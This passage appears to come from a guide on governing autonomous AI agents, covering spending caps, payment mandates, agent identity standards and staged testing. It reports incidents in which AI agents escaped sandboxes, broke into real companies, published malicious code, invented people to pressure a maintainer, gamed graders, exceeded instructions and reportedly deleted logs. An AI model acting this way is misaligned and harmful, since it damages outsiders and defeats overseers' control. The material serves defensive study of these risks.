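and places the hold in the same step, so that no other task can get in between. The first $80 purchase passes, because 400 + 0 + 80 is under 500. The second fails, because 400 + 80 + 80 is 560. Once the purchase goes through, the ledger moves the real price from H to S and releases anything left over.

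This works only if the ledger has the maximum cost in advance. For a dataset, that is the price. For a model call, the operator can calculate it from the length of the prompt and a cap on the answer's length. A server has no final price, so the ledger can hold one hour's rent at a time and shut the server down when the next hold fails.

Reservations can halt an agent while most of its budget is unspent. If a call could cost $2 but usually costs 20 cents, ten simultaneous calls will reserve $20 but usually spend about $2. Tasks that crash can also leave reservations in place. Releasing an old reservation automatically is risky because the charge may still arrive, so the ledger should first check with the supplier whether the payment went through. None of this limits spending that bypasses the ledger, as the $453 Codex session shows.

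### Many small charges

The accounting agent's 15,000 calls cost about $3.30 each, so all of them could have passed a $5 limit per call. A per-item cap doesn't restrict the number of charges, so it limits total spending only when combined with a cap on that number.

A second case is similar, though the evidence for it is much weaker. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) reported that a single request to Codex in July 2026 led to 826 child tasks and an estimated $78,000 in token costs, or about $94 per task. The user had asked Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product, but the work spread to login systems, audits and release preparation. Nobody has confirmed the total, which is based on token counts from the user's own machine rather than an invoice. Such counts can be badly wrong. In *GPT-5.6*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user withdrew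 a claim of 9.31 billion "billed tokens" after finding that 97.9% of them were cached text that the program had resent, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate.

A limit of $100 per task would have allowed these tasks, which cost an estimated $94 each. That estimate is in doubt, but if the real cost was a tenth of it, each task cost about $9 and would still have been under the limit.

Child tasks should therefore share their parent's budget instead of receiving their own. If the heat-pump agent has $50 for computing and starts five child tasks, they share the $50. The operator can also limit how many tasks an agent may start and how often it may retry. The accounting agent should have stopped and asked for help after failing three times to format the same record. Such a rule takes little effort to add and would have ended the run long before a spending cap would have.

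### One payment under a signed mandate

For purchases, the seller and the payment company can also check the limit, using Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* listed American Express, Mastercard and PayPal among the more than 60 supporters AP2 had at launch. The launch version used "intent" and "cart" mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces these with Checkout Mandates, which cover what the agent may buy, and Payment Mandates, which cover how it may pay.

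A mandate is a signed permission. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, and a closed mandate covers one exact purchase. Suppose the heat-pump firm wants a sales dataset for at most $200 from one of three sellers by Friday, and nobody will be there when the agent buys it.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate with these conditions. Both include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them without the matching private key. They also carry an expiry time, which the specification recommends making as short as the task allows.
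2. A person at the firm reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model, and signs them.
3. The agent finds a dataset for $180. The seller sends back a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the seller's checkout, so if anyone changes the price, the hash no longer matches.
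5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the firm's payment details. The provider checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the firm's conditions. If everything fits, it returns a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the seller the credential and the Checkout Mandates. The seller makes its own comparison with the conditions, confirms the hash and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
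7. The seller issues a receipt for the checkout and the processor issues one for the payment. If a check fails, the receipt contains the error instead.

The specification treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires every check to run in ordinary code, not a language model. If a web page leads the agent to order a $900 package, the credential provider refuses because the price exceeds the $200 limit. According to the specification for UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

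The payment side receives only a hash of the checkout, which helps keep the firm's purchases private. With a hash alone, someone could hash every likely order and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring the seller to use a type of signature that comes out differently each time.

It is harder to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. If the agent could present the firm's $200 permission five times, it could spend $1,000. The specification forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But this rule depends on the shopping agent's compliance, while the rest of the design avoids relying on the agent. The firm should ask its credential provider whether it independently counts how often a mandate is used, and test the answer with a small purchase.

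When a person is available, the firm can skip the open mandates and have that person see the finished checkout and sign for that exact purchase. This is similar to the approval gate in Podala Narasimha's gateway. It is safer, but it brings back the problem that people stop reading approval requests.

The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence if the firm later disputes the purchase, although the specification leaves it to others to handle disputes. They can prove what the firm allowed and what the seller offered, but not that the dataset was worth $180. The next section covers how a seller can tell who is responsible for the signature.

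### Card tokens and stablecoins

AP2 covers permission to pay, but a separate payment method has to move the money. AP2's documentation lists credit and debit cards among the methods supported in its first version, with bank transfers and digital currencies to follow.

A card-network token is a substitute for a card number. The network that issues it can tie it to one merchant or device, so a thief who copies it from the agent's logs can do little with it elsewhere. The issuing bank, not the token, controls the amount when the seller asks it to authorise the charge, and the bank can decline before the seller hands over the goods. If the goods turn out to be fake, the cardholder can dispute the charge.

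x402 is an open standard for paying over the web, often in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that aim to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The agent asks a server for something, say a page of price data. The server replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", and its terms. Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* shows that the reply can list several ways to pay, from which the caller chooses one. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again. The server, or a helper service called a facilitator, then verifies the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain.

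According to Cloudflare's documentation, the client needs only a crypto wallet, not an account with the seller, and the facilitator never holds the funds. This is convenient for an agent buying a hundred pages at a cent each, because card fees would make those purchases very expensive. But it also means there is no bank to stop a bad payment.

| | Card-network token | x402 stablecoin payment |
|---|---|---|
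| What the agent needs | A token from the operator's card | A funded crypto wallet |
| Who can refuse before payment | The bank, the network or the seller | The wallet software or the seller |
| Limit by merchant | The network can enforce it | The wallet software has to enforce it |
| Limit on the total | The card's credit limit or balance | The wallet's balance |
| After a bad purchase | The cardholder can dispute the charge | The buyer depends on a voluntary refund |

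The timing of settlement affects metering. The blockchain project Monad documents a sequence in which the server delivers the page before settling the payment, whereas Stripe's version settles first. When settlement comes last, the agent may have signed ten payments while its wallet still shows the full balance. It can't spend more than the wallet holds, because the later transfers would fail. But if the firm has put $500 in the wallet and wants the agent to stop at $50, the firm's software must count signed payments instead of relying on the balance.

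The heat-pump firm buys one or two datasets from established sellers, so a restricted card suits it better. For an agent that buys many tiny items from strangers, a wallet with $20 in it may be reasonable, since $20 is then the most anyone can take.

### What a budget cannot stop

Some of the worst things an agent can do cost almost nothing. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was a blog post, which would have used very little of even a strict budget. According to Lan Tian, the DN42 agent also built a website with notes on how people in the network's chat channel behaved, which must have been a tiny part of its bill. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Editing a wiki page usually costs nothing beyond the computing, and OpenAI runs its own models. The accounting agent, which could write directly to the company's billing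 databases, wasted money and also disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

An agent that earns money may never hit a limit based on its balance. For example, if it starts with $500, spends $30 a day and earns $40 a day selling reports, its balance grows by $10 a day. A $500 limit on total spending would stop it after about 17 days, whatever it earns. The operator should therefore limit total spending without offsetting it against income, and have income paid into an account the agent can't access. Self-funding agents lack this separation because they are designed to keep their own income.

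Spending limits don't catch the use of free resources. METR was not paying for the credits that the attackers used, so even close monitoring of its spending might have missed the theft. Criminals deliberately look for free or shared access. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes automated systems that register accounts and pool them to get around the billing limits on commercial models. An agent that can open accounts could do the same with free trials. Its operator would pay nothing while somebody else bore the cost, and only a limit on opening accounts would help.

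### Money as the main brake

There is a good case for relying on spending limits first. A budget works even if nobody predicted what the agent would do wrong, because calls cost the same whether the cause is a planted instruction, a software fault or a badly written task. The accounting agent had no attacker, and Churchill argues that security testing would therefore never have found the problem. Almost every agent also needs paid computing to keep running, so an agent that runs out of money stops, and so do any copies that depend on the same account. Someone who knows nothing about language models can also check a spending limit more easily than most other guardrails.

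The argument against spending limits is that cost is a poor measure of harm. An agent may spend $400 on data for an honest market study but only a few cents on computing to make a false accusation. A budget small enough to prevent the accusation would also prevent the study. As models get cheaper, the same $50 pays for more actions, so a limit that was cautious last year may be loose today.

Money is also one of the easier losses to repair. AWS later cut the DN42 bill by about 71%, to $1,894, whereas the harm from a libel is much harder to undo once people have read it.

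Stopping an agent as soon as it reaches its spending limit can itself do damage. An agent that runs out of money halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in two incompatible pieces, so the operator should reserve enough for a clean shutdown. Strangers can also drain a budget on purpose. Lan Tian describes trying tarpits on the DN42 agent, traps that feed a language model endless junk to waste its time. A cap limits the operator's losses, but whoever sets the trap can still halt the agent by using up its budget.

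On balance, every agent should have a budget, because it takes little effort to set and limits how long a mistake can continue. It is the main safeguard only against the operator's own losses. For the heat-pump firm, the budget might be a $500 card restricted to three sellers and $50 of prepaid model credit with automatic top-up switched off, with no cloud account. Publishing the blog post about a competitor costs nothing, so a budget wouldn't stop it and a person still has to approve it.

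## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The heat-pump firm's agent now has narrow permissions, an approval gate and a $500 card, but a data seller can't see these limits. When the agent requests a price list, the seller's server receives a few lines of text from a computer that has never contacted it before. The seller may want to know whether an agent sent the request, whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do. Engineers have proposed a separate mechanism for each question.

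| The seller's question | Mechanism | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Signed web request | The sender holds a key published at a particular web address | Whether unsigned visitors are people or agents |
| Whose agent is it? | Agent identifier | Which agent this is, and who has registered as its operator | Whether the operator is paying attention |
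| What may it do? | Delegation credential | Who gave the agent this permission, and until when | Whether the agent will use the permission sensibly |

### Is it an agent?

Websites already try to recognise automated visitors, but their methods are weak. Each request includes the name of the browser or program that sent it, and a programmer can put any name there. A rented server's IP address shows which cloud company owns the machine, but not who rented it. A shared password would be more reliable, but an agent that visits thousands of sites would need a separate one for each.

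In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) give these as reasons for Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Whoever runs the agent creates two linked keys. They keep the private key and publish the public one at a fixed location on their own domain, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and any website can check the signature with the public key without arranging anything beforehand.

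The web address that holds the keys is the identifier, so the agent's provider can replace its keys regularly without losing the reputation attached to the address. A website can allow, slow down or block requests identified by that address.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from that address signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Signatures let honest agents declare themselves, but most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

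Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell agents from people. Only agents were supposed to post, while people could only read. Owners claimed their agents by posting a message on the social network X. This linked each agent to a person's account but didn't show that software had written the agent's posts, and at first the site had no way to check. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, posted as an agent by copying the commands that agents used.

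In February Moltbook added a puzzle in scrambled text, with a time limit that a language model can meet much more easily than a person. But a person can have a language model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like, so a correct answer shows only that the poster has access to a model. Tests meant to keep agents out have the same weakness, since an agent's owner can solve the test and then let the agent continue.

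Even a real agent account on Moltbook might have been under someone else's control, because the site's database was so poorly protected that a stranger could take over any agent until Moltbook fixed the problem. Researchers at the security firm Wiz also found that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. For most purposes, a website needs to know who is responsible for an account more than whether a person or a model wrote a particular post. Cloudflare, which runs security services for many websites, similarly notes that sites welcome some bots and want to keep some people out.

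### Whose agent is it?

Suppose the heat-pump firm rents its agent from a hosting company, which signs the requests of all its customers. The seller can identify the hosting company, but not the firm. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) covers a November 2026 paper in which Cloudflare argues that this arrangement makes websites pay when, for example, a customer disputes an order. A site that can't tell the hosting company's customers apart may have to block all of them to stop one. Cloudflare now offers sites a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent, so they can block that account alone.

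Alan Chan and other researchers proposed a more informative identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an agent would have its own ID, which others could use to look up facts about the system, such as its past incidents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) similarly recommends recording an agent's model, version and capabilities, so that a site can give riskier agents less access. This white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

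A registry would let websites find this information. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. The heat-pump agent's card might give its purpose as market research and its rate as 30 requests a minute. If the agent made 3,000 requests a minute, the seller would know that something was wrong and whom to contact.

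A registry's reliability depends on how well each entry is checked. South warns that one registration method for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets any program obtain credentials without any link to a real developer or company. Some proposals also let an agent manage its own keys. A self-funding agent could then prove that it was the same agent from one day to the next, but an injured party might still have no person to contact.

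### What may it do?

The firm could give the agent an employee's password for the seller's website, which South calls impersonation. The seller's records would show the agent's actions as the employee's, so nobody could tell from them whether the employee or the agent had placed a particular order.

A delegation credential identifies both an AI agent and the person it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed three linked records: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third grants the agent specified powers on the user's behalf. The design builds on OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to their email account without giving the app their password. The app instead receives a token, a piece of data it presents to show what it may do.

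According to South, OAuth already works well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. The company runs a single login system, sets everyone's permissions there and can switch the agent off centrally. The heat-pump agent is a harder case because it deals with outside companies and may keep working when no one is present.

### One request from start to finish

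Web Bot Auth covers only signatures and leaves permissions to other standards, so a seller has to combine it with those standards to answer all three questions. For the heat-pump agent, that could work as follows.

1. **Permission.** An employee logs in to the seller's website and allows the agent to download one sales dataset by Friday. The seller issues a token naming the firm, the agent, the permitted action and the expiry date. (Payment needs its own permission, such as the mandates described under "Spending limits".)
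2. **Signature.** On Wednesday the agent requests the dataset. The hosting company's software signs the request, with an expiry time five minutes later. The signature covers the exact page and the type of action. If it covered only the seller's domain, anyone who copied it could reuse it elsewhere on the site until it expired.
3. **Key lookup.** The request includes the address of the hosting company's keys. The seller's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature. If the server can't obtain the key, it must not attribute the request to the hosting company.
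4. **Permission check.** The server reads the token and confirms that it covers this agent, this dataset and this date. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that the seller also apply limits of its own, such as asking the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible.
5. **Log entry.** The server records the firm, the agent, the permission, the request and the result. The seller sends the firm a receipt, so an employee can spot and challenge a download that nobody wanted.
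6. **Revocation.** On Thursday the firm finds that the agent has been following instructions planted on a web page, and cancels its permission. The seller marks the token as cancelled and its server refuses the next request.

The last step is quick here because the seller both issues and checks the token. Cancelling a signing key takes longer. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, so if someone steals the hosting company's private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its website. Other sites may keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public key. In Meunier and Major's example, sites can keep a copy for 24 hours, so the thief could send requests in the hosting company's name for up to a day after the key is removed.

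### When agents delegate to other agents

The heat-pump agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Suppose the dataset is in German, so the agent hires a translation agent from a second company, which hires a table-reading agent from a third. The seller now receives a request from an agent that the firm has never heard of. The seller needs to trace the permission back through both handovers and check that neither added any powers.

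If P₀ is the set of actions the firm allowed, P₁ the set passed to the translator and P₂ the set passed to the table reader, the rule is

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

which means that each agent can pass on only powers that it already has. The firm might allow its agent to read the whole dataset until Friday. The agent could let the translator read three tables until Thursday, and the translator could let the table reader open one of them for an hour.

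South describes two ways to enforce this. In the first, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates. The server can easily apply the rule and cancel tokens, but every handover has to wait for it. In the second, the agent adds restrictions to its own token and passes it on without contacting anyone. This is faster and suits agents from many companies, but it makes tokens much harder to cancel. If the firm withdraws its permission on Wednesday, the table reader may still hold a token that appears valid, and there is no clear way for the cancellation to reach it. South calls the problem largely unsolved.

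One partial remedy is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. A five-download token, for example, limits the agent to five downloads even if the cancellation arrives late. But someone has to count the downloads across all sellers. If two sellers accept the same token and don't share their records, the agent could make five downloads from each.

Agents that use a browser click the same buttons as a person, often in a session where the user has already logged in, so the website may never see a delegation credential. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to put safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a way to undo it, because these work even when nobody can tell who is clicking.

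### Agents on US government websites

In September 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Much of the later effort went into working out whose agents they were, which is a good argument for identifying agents.

OpenAI confirmed part of the activity on September 25. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or nonpublic information, and no changes to SEC systems. It said most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case, agents took public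 SEC information and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after the disclosure.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an independent investigation by the research lab Transluce, also describes more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on June 17, including a rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. The agents were apparently looking up school statistics. The requests matched a question in a public test of web research, which suggests that nobody had told the agents to hack anything. OpenAI had not confirmed the hacking attempt when Condon reported on it.

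Transluce had to identify the agents from indirect evidence. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted the same test question. This points towards OpenAI, but the tag is weaker evidence than a valid signature because anyone can type it without a private key. Other investigators also used indirect evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, set his own agent to search for odd names and repeated phrases that earlier agents had used. He belongs to a group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

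It was still unclear who was responsible for some of the activity. Cable and colleagues found aggressive probing of websites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five states. Transluce said some of it was not clearly attributable to OpenAI. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which were failed hacking attempts. The methods resembled those of agents the researchers had linked to OpenAI, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. In October, a volunteer post listed on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page described possible agent searches of historical newspapers, with the note "Model and operator unknown."

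The agencies reported no damage. The Department of Education said its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases", and an SEC spokesperson said that "no nonpublic information was accessed". Cable and colleagues also found no case in their data of agents obtaining nonpublic information.

Signatures could have shortened the investigation, though they would not have prevented any of this. Transluce told the Department of Education about the hacking attempt 100 days after it happened. If the agents had signed their requests, the department could have grouped all 200,000 under one address, limited their rate and called the company the same day. Identification helps most when a responsible company has lost track of what its agents are doing and wants to hear about it.

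### What identification cannot do

Identification does much less against someone who means harm, because that person can leave requests unsigned. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so they don't try to prevent such evasion. A site that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away almost all of its human visitors.

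Signed agents can cause harm too. If the heat-pump agent publishes a false claim about a competitor, its signature only helps the competitor find out whom to complain to. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity systems will let a site identify its visitors but won't show whether to admit them. To judge how an agent is likely to behave, a site needs other evidence, such as an independent audit. The operator's legal responsibility is a separate question.

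Identification also reduces privacy. If the heat-pump agent presents the same identifier everywhere, data sellers could compare records and work out what the firm is planning. The combined record could reveal a lot about a person whose agent books medical appointments and looks for a divorce lawyer. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys that identify an individual, and recommend that operators change their keys. Changing keys offers only limited protection because the web address stays the same.

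South suggests credentials that prove one fact and hide the rest. The heat-pump agent might prove that a registered business stands behind it without revealing which one. But if the agent then did something harmful, the seller would need a way to learn the business's name, and whoever could reveal it would have a lot of power over the agent's owner. South considers fitting such credentials into existing standards and regulations a significant unsolved challenge.

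### Who decides which agents get in

According to slides from an IETF meeting, everyone gains when agents identify themselves, because users want to automate tasks and websites want those users' business. Systems that block abuse also block useful agents because they treat all automation as suspicious. A signature would let a site exempt the useful ones.

But somebody has to decide which agents get the exception. Under the rules in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a "signed agent" generally takes directions from an end user, complies with Cloudflare's policy and runs on a platform that signs its requests. The website Agent Community accepts that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also calls it gatekeeping. Operators have to apply and reach a minimum amount of traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A small firm whose agent makes a few hundred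 requests a month could struggle to qualify, however well the agent behaves. South warns of a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

Large platforms may also want to keep out agents that compete with their own services. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that dominant platforms benefit when users find it hard to move their data or switch to a rival. Agents weaken that advantage because they can use a website even if its owner offers no official connection for other software. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, the best agents improved from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. Marro and Torr want the field to embrace this change while managing the security and legal risks. But platforms could regain much of their control if they can require agents to identify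 themselves and then refuse any they dislike.

This disagreement reached court in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and continuing after Amazon told it to stop. It argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them, partly to protect customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

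In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in a preliminary order that barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

The distinction in Chesney's order matters for every delegation credential. The heat-pump firm can prove that it authorised its agent, but that doesn't oblige a seller to deal with the agent. Amazon has a reasonable claim to know when software is operating a customer's account, because it must handle any fraud and disputed orders that may follow. Perplexity's worry is also reasonable, because a competitor can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. If honest agents regularly lose access because they sign their requests, their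 operators will have a good reason to stop signing. The heat-pump firm can work around a refusal more easily than Perplexity can, because an employee can buy the dataset by hand if a data seller won't admit agents.

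## Testing and staged access to the live internet

A signature shows a data seller whose agent is visiting, but not how the agent will behave. The heat-pump firm can learn that only by running the agent many times. It should do most of those runs where a mistake can't affect anyone else, then give the agent access to the internet in steps. Between steps, the agent must pass a deployment checkpoint by meeting conditions that the firm wrote down in advance. These precautions make sense even for an agent that writes market reports. In the summer of 2026, test agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a UK government institute all acted against real organisations or people, and all three testers knew far more about AI than the firm does.

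### Five stages of access

A release sequence for the heat-pump agent could look like this.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Entry condition | What the firm measures | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sandbox | Saved web pages and scripts, no internet | The sandbox passes an isolation check, and someone has solved each task | Finished tasks, forbidden actions, whether the agent stops when stuck | Any attempt to leave the sandbox |
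| Simulated web | Fake data shops, a fake blog and fake emails, some with planted instructions | 100 offline runs with no forbidden action | Planted instructions followed, fake secrets leaked, bad purchases | A purchase or post caused by a planted instruction |
| Approved sites, read-only | Twenty real sites, through a filter that blocks forms and logins | 300 simulated runs with no serious failure, and a tested way to stop the agent | Requests outside the list, request rate, wrong figures | An attempt to log in, post or reach another site |
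| Limited writing and buying | Blog drafts and three data sellers, with a person approving each purchase and post | 50 read-only runs that a person has checked | Requests the approver rejects, false claims in drafts, money spent | An unapproved purchase or post, or a justified complaint from an outsider |
| Open access | Any site, within the budget, with a person still approving publication | 50 supervised reports with no serious error | Incidents, complaints, changes in behaviour over time | A serious incident, or a new model or tool |

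The first two stages come from published guidance. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes a sequence of fixed offline tests, then simulation, then a supervised field trial. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends planting hazards in fake websites, documents and emails.

The three live stages combine ideas from two sources. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) advises trying a limited real connection behind hard constraints before allowing more. In *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for company agents, an agent first only reads, then prepares actions for approval, then carries out limited actions itself. Open access goes beyond even CAGE-1's top level, which covers only approved workflows. The run counts in the table are illustrations, not an accepted standard.

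The published schemes agree that an agent must qualify for wider access. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) ties each increase in autonomy to demonstrated reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, all matched to its autonomy and the sensitivity of its work. This is why the heat-pump agent returns to the simulated web when it gets a new model, even if nothing has gone wrong.

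One good report proves little, because the agent may take a different path next time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends conditions that cover whole trajectories, or results across many runs. The firm can use its logs to check a condition like "never sends card details to a site other than the three sellers, in 300 runs", but "writes accurate reports" is too vague to check.

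The survey recommends testing agents in two separate sandboxes, each with a simulated web. One tests whether the agent attempts unsafe actions on its own, and the other tests whether somebody can trick it into bypassing its limits. An agent could do well in the first and badly in the second, as some of the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied probably would have.

Read-only access can also cause harm, as the flood of requests to the Department of Education website showed. The filter should therefore cap the request rate. It should also block unfamiliar web addresses, because an agent can leak information by putting it in the address it requests.

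### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The models escaped through previously unknown software flaws and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

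OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face intrusion. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents had internet access again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

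The test itself was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the continued attacks could not have raised their scores.

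OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic finds its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

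The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environment. According to the instructions, the environment had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies it did, so a model could get online without having to escape.

- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
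- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

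Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment, according to OpenAI (2026). A test supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once, so a firm that buys testing should check the supplier's isolation as carefully as its own.

### The UK institute's open test

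The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

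In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no real-world harm, but said that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and that this depended on people being alert.

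AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it sometimes occurred even when agents had everything they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

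### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. The models had read that they were in a simulation, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised this assessment because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning. It now found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

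The case against Mythos 5 rests on several experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it still published about as often as before. A blunt statement that the target was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing there.

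When Anthropic reran the moment at which the research model had stopped on realising that its target was real, the model usually carried on. The original stop had been July's most encouraging result, because it made the research model seem the best behaved. A firm that gave an agent wider access after seeing it stop once would make the same mistake of treating a single stop as evidence of reliable behaviour.

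Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model tried seven more times to quit, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine. Every test needs a working way for the agent to quit, which is easy to check.

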